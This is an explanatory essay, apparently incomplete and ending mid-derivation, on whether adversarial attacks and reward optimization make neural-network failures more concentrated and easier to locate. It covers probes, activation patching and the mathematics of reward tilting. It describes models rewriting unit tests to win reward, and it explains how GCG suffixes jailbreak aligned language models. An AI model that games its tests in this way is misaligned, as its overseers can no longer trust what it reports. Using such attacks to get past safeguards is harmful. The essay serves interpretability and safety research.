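# Does optimizing against a model make its failures more structured and easier to locate?

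## What does it mean for a failure to be structured or localizable?

A neural network is a program that acquires its behaviour in training, when an algorithm adjusts millions or billions of internal numbers, called weights, to improve its outputs. Networks make mistakes when they label images, write code and answer questions. Most of these mistakes turn up in ordinary use, but some turn up because a person or an automated process searched for them. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the study of what networks compute internally, disagree about whether searching affects the kind of failure found. Failures produced by a search might come from a few mechanisms that researchers can find inside the network and describe, while ordinary failures have more scattered causes. To test that idea, researchers need to define how concentrated failures must be to count as structured, and what evidence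 shows that a mechanism has been located.

A natural failure is an error on an input that nobody chose in order to cause one. In October 2025, for example, gun-detection software at Kenwood High School in Maryland raised a false alert about a student who had been eating Doritos while he waited for a ride home. *What is Omnilalert?* (Matthews, 2026) reports that, according to a lawsuit, the software estimated a 90 percent probability of a firearm. The state's inspector general for education traced the alert to the student's hand movements and the object's position and reflective properties. Language models, which produce text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, also fail naturally when they sometimes get three-digit additions wrong.

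The next two failures were each the result of a search. In *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017) computed a surface pattern for a toy turtle that would make an image classifier label it "rifle", a label they had chosen at random. They printed the turtle in colour and photographed it 100 times from many viewpoints. The classifier returned "rifle" for 82 photographs, another wrong label for 16 and "turtle" for 2. It labelled an unaltered print of the same turtle correctly every time.

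In the remaining case, *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) trained two small language models on LeetCode programming problems. Code that compiled earned 0.5 points, and code that passed every unit test earned 3 more. The models also had write access to the function that runs the tests, though they were never prompted to use it. Within roughly the first ten training steps, they were rewriting the tests, mostly without benefit because their solutions couldn't pass the new tests. But a solution that did pass the rewritten tests would earn the 3 points, so training would reinforce the rewriting.

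The turtle and the rewritten tests are optimized failures because a process searched for them, either by changing an input or by training a model for reward. An attack that a person writes without automated search is somewhere between these and the accidental failures.

### Two kinds of pressure

An attacker who goes after a finished model leaves its weights alone and changes the input. Starting from an image x, the attacker looks for a nearby image x′ that makes the model favour a chosen wrong label y:

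maximize log P(y | x′) over x′, subject to ‖x′ − x‖ < ε

Here ε limits how much the image may change. The attacker can compute the gradient, which gives the direction of change in each pixel that raises the score fastest, and then take many small steps along it. Athalye and colleagues averaged this objective over simulated viewpoints, lighting and camera noise so that the pattern would still work when photographed.

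Text can't be changed in arbitrarily small steps because tokens are discrete. The attack in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023) works around this by adding a string of tokens after the user's request, which stays unchanged. The search uses gradients to find candidate token swaps and keeps the ones that make the model more likely to comply. The result, called a GCG suffix (for "greedy coordinate gradient"), is a mostly meaningless string that gets the model to answer a request it would otherwise refuse.

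Reinforcement learning instead changes the model and keeps the grader fixed. The model makes an attempt, the grader gives it a numerical score called the reward, and the training algorithm adjusts the weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. As *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) stresses, this process optimizes the reward as implemented, even if the designer intended something else. Reward hacking occurs when the two differ and the model scores high without doing what the reward was meant to measure.

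That makes it harder to decide where the flaw is. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) separates rewards that are themselves wrong from environments that leave a way around a reasonable reward, and acknowledges that the boundary is fuzzy. The LeetCode case belongs mostly in the second group, since passing tests is a sensible thing to reward and the mistake was a file permission. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) sorts hacks by what they exploit: surface features, such as length, that correlate with reward; the blind spots of a model acting as judge; or tests and logs that the trained model can rewrite. All of these are outside the trained network.

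But training has also changed the network. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) recommends that researchers report whether the behaviour persists once they close the loophole. Suppose they make the test file read-only. If the model goes back to solving problems, the flaw was mainly in the set-up. If it starts writing code that recognizes the test cases and returns memorized answers, training has given it a more general tendency to game the tests. The set-up and the weights can both be at fault. A hundred hacks may look alike only because the grader had one loophole, in which case their similarity is weak evidence about how the network is organized.

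### Looking inside the network

At each layer, and for text, at each token position, a network computes a list of numbers called an activation. We can treat this list as a point in a space with one dimension per number. A direction is a line in that space, and how far an activation lies along it can measure a concept. For an activation of (2, 1) and a direction of (0.6, 0.8), the measurement is 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2. Real activations have hundreds or thousands of numbers, but the arithmetic is the same.

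A feature is a direction that responds to one property of the input or the behaviour, such as the text being in French. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) adds the requirement that changing the feature should also change the behaviour that goes with the concept. It treats the idea that concepts lie along straight directions as a useful approximation with known counterexamples.

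A single entry of an activation rarely stands for one thing, probably because networks store more features than they have dimensions. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a separately trained tool that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few features from a dictionary, which is often several times larger than the activation. If an attack changes an activation, researchers can list which features switched on or off. Researchers still need to check these features, because Barez and colleagues warn that many extracted features may have no causal role.

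A probe is a small classifier that reads one property from a model's activations. In *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models*, Sun, Stolfo and Sachan (2025) used probes to study addition errors. The probes could read both the answer the model was about to give and the correct answer, even when the model got the sum wrong. Detectors based on these probes predicted with over 90% accuracy whether the model would be right. So the correct sum can be present in the activations without reaching the output, though a probe can't show whether the model uses the information it finds.

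To test whether a model uses a piece of information, researchers intervene on its activations. In activation patching, they copy activations from one run into another and see how the output changes. In an example from *PatchLens* (2026), they run a model on "The Eiffel Tower is in", save an activation, then run the model on "The Colosseum is in" with the saved activation in place of the original. If the answer moves from "Rome" towards "Paris", the copied activation carried the information about the landmark. Ablation is a cruder method in which researchers replace an activation with zeros or with its average.

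Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, point out that copying from a good run into a bad one tests whether a component is sufficient to restore the behaviour, while copying from a bad run into a good one tests whether it is necessary. If an output needs both component A and component B, breaking either one breaks the output, but repairing A alone doesn't restore it while B is still broken. If either component is enough on its own, repairing one restores the output but breaking one has no effect, so a researcher who only breaks components one at a time will conclude that neither matters.

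### Concentration, localization and legibility

People who call a failure "structured" may mean that it is concentrated, localizable or legible. Failures are concentrated to the degree that many of them share a few types, directions or features. A failure is localizable if someone can find a small part of the network whose removal stops the failure or whose transplant causes it. That part is legible to the degree that a person can describe it in terms somebody else could test, for example by predicting which new inputs will activate it.

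Failures can be concentrated in a single type even when nobody has located their cause. In *Reliability Under Randomness* (2026), every failure of the language model Qwen2.5-3B on a set of numerical questions was a numeric error in the correct format. These failures are all of one type, but knowing that doesn't help researchers decide which layer to look at. Conversely, each of fifty failures might have its own small cause, so researchers could locate all fifty and find no two in the same place.

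A failure may also be localizable without being legible. Barez and colleagues define a concept as a reusable unit of information that need not have any natural human description. Removing a direction might stop an attack every time even though nobody can say what the direction represents. Conversely, a clear explanation of a failure, such as "the model prefers long answers", can be correct even when the computation behind it is spread across the whole network. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026) raises the related concern that methods forcing a sparse explanation can miss the distributed parts of a real mechanism.

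Even inside the network, one kind of simplicity does not guarantee another. *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (2026) compared the SAE features and circuits of matched language models, some with standard training and some with adversarial training, which uses attacked inputs. A circuit is a subset of connected components that is enough to reproduce a behaviour. According to the title, simple representations did not always come with small circuits, and how far the two diverged depended on the threshold.

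Failures can be concentrated individually or as a set. Suppose each of ten attacks changes just five features in a dictionary of 10,000, so each attack is concentrated individually. If all ten change the same five features, the attacks are also concentrated as a set, and a defender has five features to watch. If each attack changes a different five, the defender has fifty to watch, and an eleventh attack would add more. Failures can also be concentrated as a set but not individually, as when every failure changes the same 2,000 features. A finding that "only a few features change" describes a single failure, but is easy to misread as describing the set.

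Concentration is also different from frequency. *EvalSafetyGap* cites a benchmark on which the language model DeepSeek-V3 exploited loopholes in 0.6% of cases and R1-Zero, a version of it trained with reinforcement learning, did so in 13.9%. Those rates don't show whether the extra exploits all used the same loophole or many different ones.

### Putting numbers on it

A convenient measure for types of failure is the effective number of types, 1/Σp², where p is each type's share of the failures. Ten equally common types give Σp² = 10 × 0.1² = 0.1, so the effective number is 10. If one of the ten types accounts for 91% of failures and the other nine for 1% each, then Σp² = 0.8281 + 0.0009 = 0.829, and the effective number falls to about 1.2. Σp² is the chance that two failures drawn at random are of the same type. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language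 Models* (2026) uses a similar probability, the chance that several wrong answers drawn without replacement all coincide, as the baseline for judging whether different models fail alike.

The effective number of failure types depends on how the failures are labelled. *Results and Retrospective Analysis of the CODS 2025 AssetOpsBench Challenge* (2026), an analysis of entries to a competition for AI agents, has 36,884 annotated failures under 999 different titles, many of them overlapping in meaning. Merging the near-synonyms would lower the effective number without any change in the models. The number of types found also depends on how many failures there are. In *ProbeLLM* (2026), models with higher error rates also had more clusters of failures, with a correlation of 0.864. *The Architecture of Errors* (2026) argues that a few recurring patterns cover most ordinary failures, but it treats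 the full list of patterns as growing with the number of failures observed. Comparing raw counts of types from 5,000 accidents and 50 attacks would therefore be misleading. The effective number is less sensitive to sample size because rare types barely change it, but it is still safer to compare samples of equal size.

One can compare the sets of features that change in two failures using the Jaccard overlap, which is the number of features in both sets divided by the number in either. If each set has ten features and they share five, the overlap is 5/15, or a third. That is far more than chance, since two random sets of ten from a dictionary of 10,000 would share 0.01 features on average. But if some features switch on for nearly any unusual input, random sets are too easy a baseline to beat, and pairs of natural failures are a better one.

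Papers usually report a probe's AUC ("area under the curve"), which is the chance that the probe gives a higher score to a randomly chosen failure than to a randomly chosen success. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect separation. If two failures score 0.9 and 0.4 and two successes score 0.6 and 0.1, three of the four possible pairs are in the right order, so the AUC is 0.75. A high AUC means that the probe can detect failures, but not necessarily that the failures are localized.

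Localizing a failure requires a causal measure, such as the flip rate after ablation. Researchers remove the suspected part of the model, rerun the inputs that caused failures, and count the share that now produce correct behaviour. The flip rate means little on its own, because shutting down the whole network would stop every jailbreak. Researchers also need to report the flip rate after removing a random part of the same size, and how many previously correct answers the original removal spoils.

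Ablation can also understate a cause. Heimersheim and Nanda describe backup components that take over when researchers disable the usual one. In one study, the backups made up for about 70% of the lost effect, so researchers saw only 30% of it. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, found that changing the metric or the way of corrupting the input could lead to quite different conclusions about which components were important. Two studies may therefore locate the same failure in different places only because they used different patching methods.

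### The comparison a fair test needs

In both the Doritos alert and the printed turtle, a model labelled a harmless object as a gun. Comparing the two cases can't show whether optimization concentrates failures, because they came from different models. Researchers need to compare optimized and natural failures of the same model, with the same bad behaviour, and measure both in the same way.

*Beyond Content Safety* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) comes close enough to a fair test to show why each condition matters. Its annotators sorted flawed chains of reasoning into six types of error, using some chains from ordinary benchmarks and some from models under four different attacks. Ordinary errors were mainly faulty logic and miscalculation, with a fair number of misread questions. Under BadChain, an attack that plants corrupted worked examples in the prompt, 91.7% of errors were of one type,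 drifting away from the goal, which gives an effective number of error types of about 1.2. This apparent concentration is hard to interpret because the attacked models and tasks differed from those in the natural sample, and an attack that works by redirecting the reasoning could hardly have produced much else. The other three attacks each had a different most common error. Pooling all four attacks with equal weight gives roughly four to five effective types out of a possible six, based on the published shares. A fair test therefore has to draw on several attack methods, since a single method can produce a narrow range of errors even when attacks as a group do not.

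"The same bad behaviour" is hard to define for reward hacking, because the natural failure is code that fails its tests and the optimized failure is code that passes them by cheating. The comparison needs a behaviour that can occur in both cases, such as submitting a program that does not solve the problem. *From Rebound to Remedy* includes a suitable control, baseline runs on the same problems without write access to the tests.

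*Uncovering Why LLMs Fail* (Ding, Fan and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to the full design. It applied the same seven probes to ordinary and attacked runs of the same Qwen2.5 models. The probes track roles in reasoning such as recalling facts, committing to an answer and checking it. Across four model sizes, the ratio of checking to commitment activity was 4.2 in correct runs and 1.1 in ordinary failures. For the attacks, the study paired each altered prompt with its clean version and counted the pairs in which the model's behaviour flipped from good to bad. The choice of denominator matters, because on reasoning tasks the smallest model flipped in 6.2% of all pairs but in 26.1% of the pairs where it had answered the clean prompt correctly.

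The attacks showed up on the same probes as the ordinary failures, but not in one common pattern. Flips on reasoning tasks came with changes in calculation and rule-following, while flips from refusal to compliance came with changes in commitment. Ding and colleagues call this "a shared coordinate system, not a shared single route". It is only mild evidence against the idea that pressure makes all failures go through one mechanism, because the attacks follow set recipes, such as a false premise or an instruction to skip checking, and the attacker never sees the model's hidden states, which makes them closer to hand-written attacks than to a GCG suffix.

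## Why would optimization concentrate failures?

A search for failures discards most of the candidates it tries. An attacker keeps the change to the input that does the most damage for its size, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring outputs more common. If one weakness is easier to exploit or better rewarded than the others, many separate searches should end up using it, whereas accidental failures aren't selected this way. Theorists can make this argument exact for a very simple classifier and for an idealized form of training, which also shows which assumptions might fail in a real network.

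### A linear classifier

A linear classifier multiplies each of an image's 10,000 pixel values by a weight, adds up the results and a constant b, and chooses between two labels by the sign of the total. This total is the image's score, w·x + b, where x is the list of pixel values and w is the list of weights, scaled so that their squares add up to 1. An image with a score of 1 is therefore at a distance of 1 from the boundary between the two labels. This distance is the image's margin.

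Adding a perturbation r changes the score by w·r, which is the length of r times the cosine of the angle between r and w. The smallest successful attack points in the opposite direction to w and has length 1. If the weights are all about the same size, this attack changes each pixel by about 0.01 on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white), which a person would hardly notice.

On average, only 1/10,000 of a random perturbation's squared length lies along w, because its squared cosines with any 10,000 perpendicular axes add up to 1. A random perturbation of length L therefore moves the score up or down by about L/√10,000, or L/100. At a length of about 100, a one-standard-deviation change in the score equals the margin, so only about 16% of random perturbations flip the label. A typical pixel then changes by about 1, the whole range from black to white.

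The shortest attacks on images with the same label all point the same way, so any two have a cosine of 1. Random perturbations that happen to flip the label point against w slightly more than other random perturbations do, but only about 0.025% of their squared length lies along w, and two of them have a cosine of about 0.0002. A researcher could find the shared direction from a single optimized attack, but would have to average about 4,300 random failures before that direction made up half of the average's squared length.

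But both kinds of failure happen because the score fell below zero. A linear classifier has only one mechanism, so it can't show that optimization picks out one mechanism among many. It does show that an optimized input contains little besides the part that causes the failure, which makes the cause easier to see.

The review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) credits Goodfellow and colleagues with proposing that deep networks are vulnerable to adversarial examples because they behave almost linearly. In *Robustness of classifiers*, Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016) proved that if the boundaries between nearby pairs of classes are nearly flat, random noise in d dimensions must be roughly √d times as long as the shortest attack to change the predicted class.

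Fawzi and colleagues also considered an attacker who can search only within a random subspace of m dimensions. This attacker needs a perturbation about √(d/m) times as long as the shortest one. They tested the formula on four image networks, with m as small as a hundredth of d, and the average lengths they measured were between 1.00 and 1.10 times the prediction.

That intermediate case complicates the idea that optimization concentrates failures. In the 10,000-pixel example, an attacker confined to 100 random dimensions needs a perturbation of length only about 10, and only 1% of its squared length lies along w. Two attackers confined to different random subspaces would produce perturbations with a cosine of about 0.01, even though both had optimized as well as they could. So optimized failures look alike only if the searches are free to change the same things. Fawzi and colleagues illustrated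 this with a perturbation built entirely from faint copies of "NIPS", "SPAIN" and "2016". The network labelled the altered image "Pineapple", although it looked the same as the original.

### More than one way across the boundary

An attacker may also be allowed a larger perturbation than the shortest attack requires. If the margin is 1 and the attacker can use a length of 5, any perturbation of that length whose cosine with −w is at least 1/5 will flip the label. Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017), in *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, proved that the maximum number of mutually perpendicular directions with a cosine of α to a given vector is 1/α², as long as the space has that many dimensions. A cosine of 1/5 therefore allows 25 mutually perpendicular attacks.

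Each of the 25 perturbations still works because it has a component of length 1 against w. Comparing the perturbations with each other would make the attacks look scattered, even though measuring their effect on the score would reveal a single mechanism. The overlap between attacked inputs can therefore badly understate how much the attacks share inside the network.

Tramèr and colleagues used this construction to count attack directions in networks that classify handwritten digits. With perturbations of length 5, they found an average of 44 perpendicular directions that fooled a small fully connected network, and 25 of these also fooled a second network. For a pair of convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters across the whole image, 15 directions fooled the first network and 2 of these also fooled the second. All of these counts are above one but small compared with the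 784 pixels in each image. Six years later, *PubDef* (2023) compared 264 attacks on each of three photographs. It found some evidence that a few directions accounted for most of the variation among attacks, but only for attacks computed on models that had robust training.

All of those counts are for one image at a time. In a deep network, the gradient takes the place of w and varies from input to input. For example, if a network's score is max(0, x₁) + max(0, x₂), only small changes to x₁ affect the score at the point (2, −1), and only small changes to x₂ affect it at (−1, 2). The best small attacks on these two inputs are therefore perpendicular. Optimization can thus concentrate each attack on a few directions without concentrating the attacks as a set. Experiments on image networks are needed to determine whether the gradients for different images act on shared features.

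Which weakness an attack exploits also depends on what the model learned. Tramèr and colleagues trained a linear model and a quadratic model to tell 3s from 7s, and over 60% of attacks on one also fooled the other. They then altered two central pixels in every image so that their values had opposite signs in 3s and the same sign in 7s. A quadratic model can detect this pattern by multiplying the two values, but a linear model can't. After retraining, ordinary gradient attacks fooled the linear model and changes to the signs of the central pixels fooled the quadratic one, but neither attack worked on the other model. If a single network had two such weaknesses at about the same distance, a search could end up at either one.

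### Training on reward

For reinforcement learning, the usual starting point is a model that produces each output y with probability π₀(y). Training looks for new probabilities π that earn a high average reward r without moving too far from the old ones:

maximize Σ π(y)·r(y) − β·KL(π‖π₀)

The KL divergence, Σ π(y)·log(π(y)/π₀(y)), measures how far π has moved from π₀, and β sets the price of moving. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) gives a short derivation of the best π. Since the probabilities must add up to 1, add a multiplier λ for that constraint and set the derivative with respect to each π(y) to zero:

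r(y) − β·(log(π(y)/π₀(y)) + 1) + λ = 0

Rearranging gives

π(y) ∝ π₀(y)·exp(r(y)/β)

Training multiplies each output's original probability by an exponential function of its reward, which is called exponential tilting. Physicists call the result a Boltzmann or Gibbs distribution, and according to *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026), researchers who fine-tune language models largely rediscovered it. A proof in *How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) implies that any other π scores lower on the training objective by β times its KL divergence from this distribution, so this distribution is the only optimum.

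Under this formula, training multiplies the ratio between the probabilities of two outputs by exp((r₁ − r₂)/β). Suppose a model has ten exploits, meaning ways to score without doing the task, and uses each in 0.1% of its outputs before training. The grader gives the exploits rewards of 1, 2 and so on up to 10, and gives all other outputs 0.

| Penalty β | Share of all outputs that are exploits | Top exploit's share of exploits | Effective number of exploits |
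|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1% | 10% | 10 |
| 5 | 3.4% | 21% | 7.6 |
| 2 | 27% | 40% | 4.0 |
| 1 | 97% | 63% | 2.2 |
| 0.5 | over 99.99% | 86% | 1.3 |

Optimization pressure concentrates the failures but also makes them far more common. When the effective number has fallen to 2.2, almost all of the model's outputs are exploits. Every exploit also keeps some probability, since an exponential is never zero. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves a version of this and uses it to argue that the penalty prevents complete collapse. But the table shows that one exploit can dominate almost completely even when the others keep a non-zero probability.

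The exploit with the highest reward does not always become the most common. If the exploit with a bonus of 10 had started out 100 times rarer than the others, its one-point advantage over the runner-up would multiply its relative probability by only 2.7 at β = 1, and the runner-up would dominate. Weak pressure favours exploits the model already uses fairly often, and rare exploits with higher rewards become common only under stronger pressure.

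Removing the KL penalty doesn't prevent the collapse. If each training step multiplies every output's probability by exp(η·r(y)), for some small step size η, and rescales, then n steps give the same formula with β = 1/(nη). Training for longer therefore has the same effect as lowering the penalty. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) likewise attributes the collapse to maximizing average reward, with the KL penalty only opposing it.

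### When reward doesn't pick a winner

All the concentration in the table comes from differences between the bonuses. If all ten exploits had a bonus of 5, then at β = 1 the share of exploits would rise from 1% to 60%, but their proportions relative to each other wouldn't change and the effective number would still be 10. This case is realistic because a grader that only checks whether the tests pass gives the same reward to every way of passing them.

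Real models may concentrate their outputs even then. The formula assumes that training can adjust the probability of every output separately, but a network produces all of them with the same weights. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained toy models that chose each token based only on the previous one, with a reward that treated all valid outputs alike. Across eight starting models, the share of valid outputs rose to 99.6% on average, but the variety of outputs collapsed. A model of the same type that kept much more of the intended variety produced valid outputs only 43% of the time. These models were too simple to be both varied and reliably valid, so training them for validity reduced their variety. Large language models are much more flexible, so the effect could be weaker in them.

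The best exploit may also differ from task to task. Suppose there are ten kinds of problem and each exploit earns the top bonus on a different one, with the other bonuses rotated to match. At β = 1, the effective number of exploits is 2.2 within each kind of problem but 10 when the failures are pooled. *Select and Improve* (2026) found that reinforcement learning can similarly teach a model to use different legitimate strategies from its pretraining data for different problems.

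On the other hand, varied training could favour a strategy that works across tasks. *Physics of RL* uses a mathematical toy model to argue that with sufficiently diverse training, reasoning about what earns reward can come to dominate even if it is rare at the start. Failures on many tasks would then share a cause, even if the cheats looked different.

Training also has to find an exploit before reinforcing it. An exploit with a base rate of 0.1% has a 37% chance of not appearing in 1,000 samples, so on average about four of the ten exploits would be missing from a batch of that size. Those that do appear become more common, which gives training more examples of them to reinforce. Geodesic's *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics* describes such "rich-get-richer" dynamics. Each run might then settle on one exploit, with different runs settling on different ones. The same can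 happen to an attacker whose search stops at a local optimum, where no small change to the input improves the attack even though a very different input would.

Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, offer a way to follow training step by step without assuming that it reaches the optimum. They score each output for some trait, such as flattery. Let s be an output's score, and let ω be its new probability divided by its old one. If the scores stay fixed, the average level of the trait changes by the covariance of ω and s, a result known in evolutionary biology as the Price equation. A trait can therefore spread without being rewarded itself, as long as it tends to occur in outputs that training makes more likely.

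To test this, Soubki and colleagues trained a small language model on multiple-choice arithmetic and rewarded only correct answers. The prompts included a suggested answer, whose accuracy they varied between experiments. The model ended up following almost every wrong suggestion in one of three runs when the suggestions were right 50% of the time, and in two of three at both 75% and 90%. When the suggestions were right 25% of the time or less, their influence stayed near zero. So the reward and the accuracy of the suggestions did not fully determine the outcome. The equation tracked the changes closely, but it explains each step only after it happens and can't predict which run will go wrong.

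None of this mathematics locates an exploit within the network. Soubki and colleagues tracked 15 SAE features inside a model while training it on word problems. Features associated with correct answers at the start generally became more active, and those associated with wrong answers became less active, mostly within the first five steps. But the layers that produce these features were frozen, so the changes came from the model writing different text, not from new features.

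Cai, Cao and colleagues (2026) provide more direct evidence about the weights in *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models*. They found that a single dominant component of the weight changes recovered over 99% of the improvement in reasoning. If reward hacking were also concentrated in one component, it would be easier to locate, but their result is about successful training.

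### Rare outputs with enormous rewards

The bonuses in the example stop at 10, but a learned grader, which is a model trained to predict human ratings, may occasionally make much bigger mistakes. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) treated reward as true usefulness plus an error. They proved that if the error is heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme values become rare more slowly than under any exponential decay, a model can reach any average reward while its KL divergence from the original model stays arbitrarily small. The extra reward comes from the error, so the model need not be any more useful than before.

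Suppose the chance of an error larger than t is 1/t³. Raising the probability of errors above 1,000 from one in a billion to one in a hundred adds at least 10 to the average reward, with a KL divergence of about 0.15. Raising the probability of errors above a million to one in 100,000 also adds at least 10, but with a KL divergence of only 0.0003. If the chance of an error larger than t were e^(−t) instead, the first change would require a KL divergence of about 10, and higher thresholds would not reduce it.

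Under heavy tails, the failures responsible for the whole rise in reward might make up only one output in 100,000, so a small sample would probably miss them. They could also be of several types, because the construction in the proof raises the probability of every output above the threshold by the same factor, leaving the mix of exploits there unchanged. The tilting formula no longer helps, because the sum needed to rescale the probabilities is infinite. Real models have a finite set of possible outputs, which keeps the sum finite, but a few enormous rewards can still dominate it.

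In theory, optimization works much better when errors are light-tailed and independent of usefulness. Kwa and colleagues showed that if usefulness also has no upper limit, it grows without bound as the penalty shrinks, so strong optimization produces good outputs along with high scores. They doubt that errors are independent of usefulness in practice, and think a dependence between the two may explain why measured usefulness can fall as training raises a learned reward.

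They also looked for heavy tails in two open reward models, using 30,000 random token sequences and 16,000 sequences written by a language model. Most of the reward distributions looked roughly normal and one was ambiguous. Because sampling rarely reaches the extremes, they searched for high-reward text with a faster version of the GCG attack. The best text they found was so improbable that using it in 1% of outputs would add about 13 units of KL divergence and raise the average reward by only a few hundredths of a point. A search over inputs can find failures in a grader that training on the same grader would almost never reach, because the model being trained would have to write that text first.

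## Do attacks on image and toy networks strike the features the model uses?

A linear classifier has one direction worth attacking, but a deep image network has many, and most perturbations that fool it look like noise. Researchers disagree about whether these attacks exploit what the network has learned about images or accidents of its training. Attacks that exploit what it has learned should be more concentrated, because the network uses that knowledge on many images, while accidents could differ from one image to the next.

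### Bugs or features

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019), Ilyas and colleagues perturbed training images so that a classifier would mistake each one for another class, then labelled each image with that class. For example, a photograph of a dog with a faint perturbation towards "cat" was labelled "cat". The labels looked wrong to people, but new networks trained on this data set did surprisingly well on ordinary images with correct labels. Ilyas and colleagues concluded that the perturbations contained patterns that really help tell cats from dogs, although people don't notice them and small changes to an image can reverse them.

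Two replies from the same year complicated this conclusion. Goh found limited evidence that part of the result came from faint traces of ordinary, visible features that had leaked into the perturbations. Nakkiran found perturbations that fooled one network but not others trained in the same way, and a new network trained on images with these perturbations learned almost nothing about real images. Adversarial examples can therefore be pure bugs, but Nakkiran had to add a term to the attack's objective to produce them.

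Attacks might exploit patterns in the data or accidents of training. If they exploit patterns, networks trained on the same data should share weaknesses, and researchers should be able to predict an attack from the features a network has learned. If they exploit accidents, attacks should depend on the training run, and knowing the network's features shouldn't help predict them. Attacks on a single network could still be concentrated in that case, because an accident might leave one weak direction that they all use.

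These predictions are hard to test on photographs because nobody has a full list of the features an image network uses. Researchers do have such a list for some small networks that add numbers.

### A network whose algorithm is known

In modular addition, numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock. With a modulus of 113, for example, 100 + 20 = 7. Small networks can learn this task perfectly, and researchers have worked out how they do it. As *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) summarizes the algorithm, the network represents each number by a few frequencies k and gives each candidate answer c the score

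score(c) = Σ cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p)

Here p is the modulus and the sum runs over the frequencies the network uses. Every cosine reaches its maximum of 1 at the correct answer. If p is 113 and the network uses only k = 1, the next number up scores 0.998, so the correct answer leads by only 0.002. With the frequencies 1, 20 and 40, the correct answer scores 3 and the next number up scores only 0.83.

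At each frequency, we can picture the number a as the hand of a dial, pointing at the angle 2πka/p. A 2026 study of attacks on these networks, *Attacking the Representation Manifold*, splits each perturbation into a phase part, which turns the hands, and an amplitude part, which changes their lengths. For a hand ending at (1, 0), adding (0, 0.1) turns it by about 5.7 degrees and hardly changes its length, while adding (−0.1, 0) shortens it by 10% without turning it. If an attack turns the hand for frequency k by an angle φₖ and multiplies its length by rₖ, the score becomes

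score(c) = Σ rₖ·cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p + φₖ)

In this idealized formula, shortening the hands alone can't change the answer, because every cosine still peaks in the right place. To make the answer too high by 1, an attacker could turn the three hands by 3.2, 63.7 and 127.4 degrees, exactly as if a had increased by 1. A smaller change might be to shorten the hands for frequencies 20 and 40 until they barely affect the answer, then turn the remaining hand by about 2 degrees. Either way, changes at frequencies the network doesn't use have no effect on the answer, so an efficient attack should concentrate on the frequencies the network does use.

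The experiments in *Attacking the Representation Manifold* confirmed this prediction. Successful gradient attacks concentrated on the network's own frequencies, and attacks restricted to those frequencies were competitive with unrestricted ones. The overlap between two networks' features also predicted how well attacks transferred between them.

In *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition*, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025) ran similar experiments with a modulus of 113. Their network used about seven of the 56 possible frequencies, so random noise would put only about an eighth of its squared length into them. They also built an attack by hand, without gradients, by adding waves at the network's frequencies, and then measured how long each kind of perturbation had to be to make the network get 0 + 0 wrong.

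| Perturbation | Length needed |
|---|---|
| Gradient attack | 0.17 |
| Waves at the network's frequencies | 0.22 |
| Change to a single input entry | 0.97 |
| Noise | 2.04 |
| Same change to every entry | 6.20 |

The hand-built attack is strong evidence that the explanation is correct, since it had to be only 1.3 times as long as the gradient attack. Noise had to be 12 times as long as the gradient attack, which is close to the factor of √113 ≈ 10.6 that Fawzi and colleagues' result suggests for nearly flat boundaries.

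None of the attacks worked on networks that used different frequencies, including networks that differed only in their random starting weights. This result doesn't fit either side of the 2019 dispute. The frequencies are useful features because the network can't add without them, but which ones it uses depends on chance during training. Attacks can therefore exploit real features and still fail to transfer.

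The same finding limits what a defender can do, because removing the frequencies that an attack uses would stop the attack but also prevent the network from adding. *Attacking the Representation Manifold* links the benefit of adversarial training to a broader set of frequencies, which takes up more of the network's capacity. If attacks still use the network's frequencies after this training, they will have to spread over more of them, so the remaining failures should be less concentrated. *Grokking Can Be Steered* also produced a network that depended on more frequencies, but it did so by changing the learning rule. Attacking that network would help show whether the extra frequencies themselves make a network robust.

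Stevinson and colleagues tried certified training, which aims to guarantee robustness to all perturbations up to a given size. At one attack size, it raised the share of answers that withstood the attack from 0% to 85%. Larger perturbations still broke the network through the frequencies it uses.

This network's optimized failures are concentrated and easy to interpret, and researchers can construct them from the explanation. But the network answers every ordinary test question correctly, so it has no natural failures to compare them with.

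### Three features in two dimensions

The adding network has enough dimensions to keep its features at right angles. Larger networks probably represent more features than they have dimensions, which researchers call superposition. Some of their directions must then overlap, so changing one feature also changes the measurements of others. This interference usually does little harm because most features are absent from any given input.

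Suppose a network has only two dimensions for three features:

- cat: (1, 0)
- dog: (0, 1)
- grass: (−0.6, 0.8)

The network labels an image "cat" if the first number in the activation is larger and "dog" if the second is. An image with 1 unit of cat, 0.8 units of dog and no grass has the activation (1, 0.8), so the label is "cat". Adding 0.15 units of grass moves the activation to (0.91, 0.92), and the label becomes "dog", although the amounts of cat and dog haven't changed.

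An attacker who can change all three features should change each one in proportion to its effect on dog's lead over cat. Stevinson and colleagues prove a general version of this for linear networks. If vᵢ is the direction of input feature i, the best change to that feature is

δᵢ ∝ vᵢ·(v_target − v_source)

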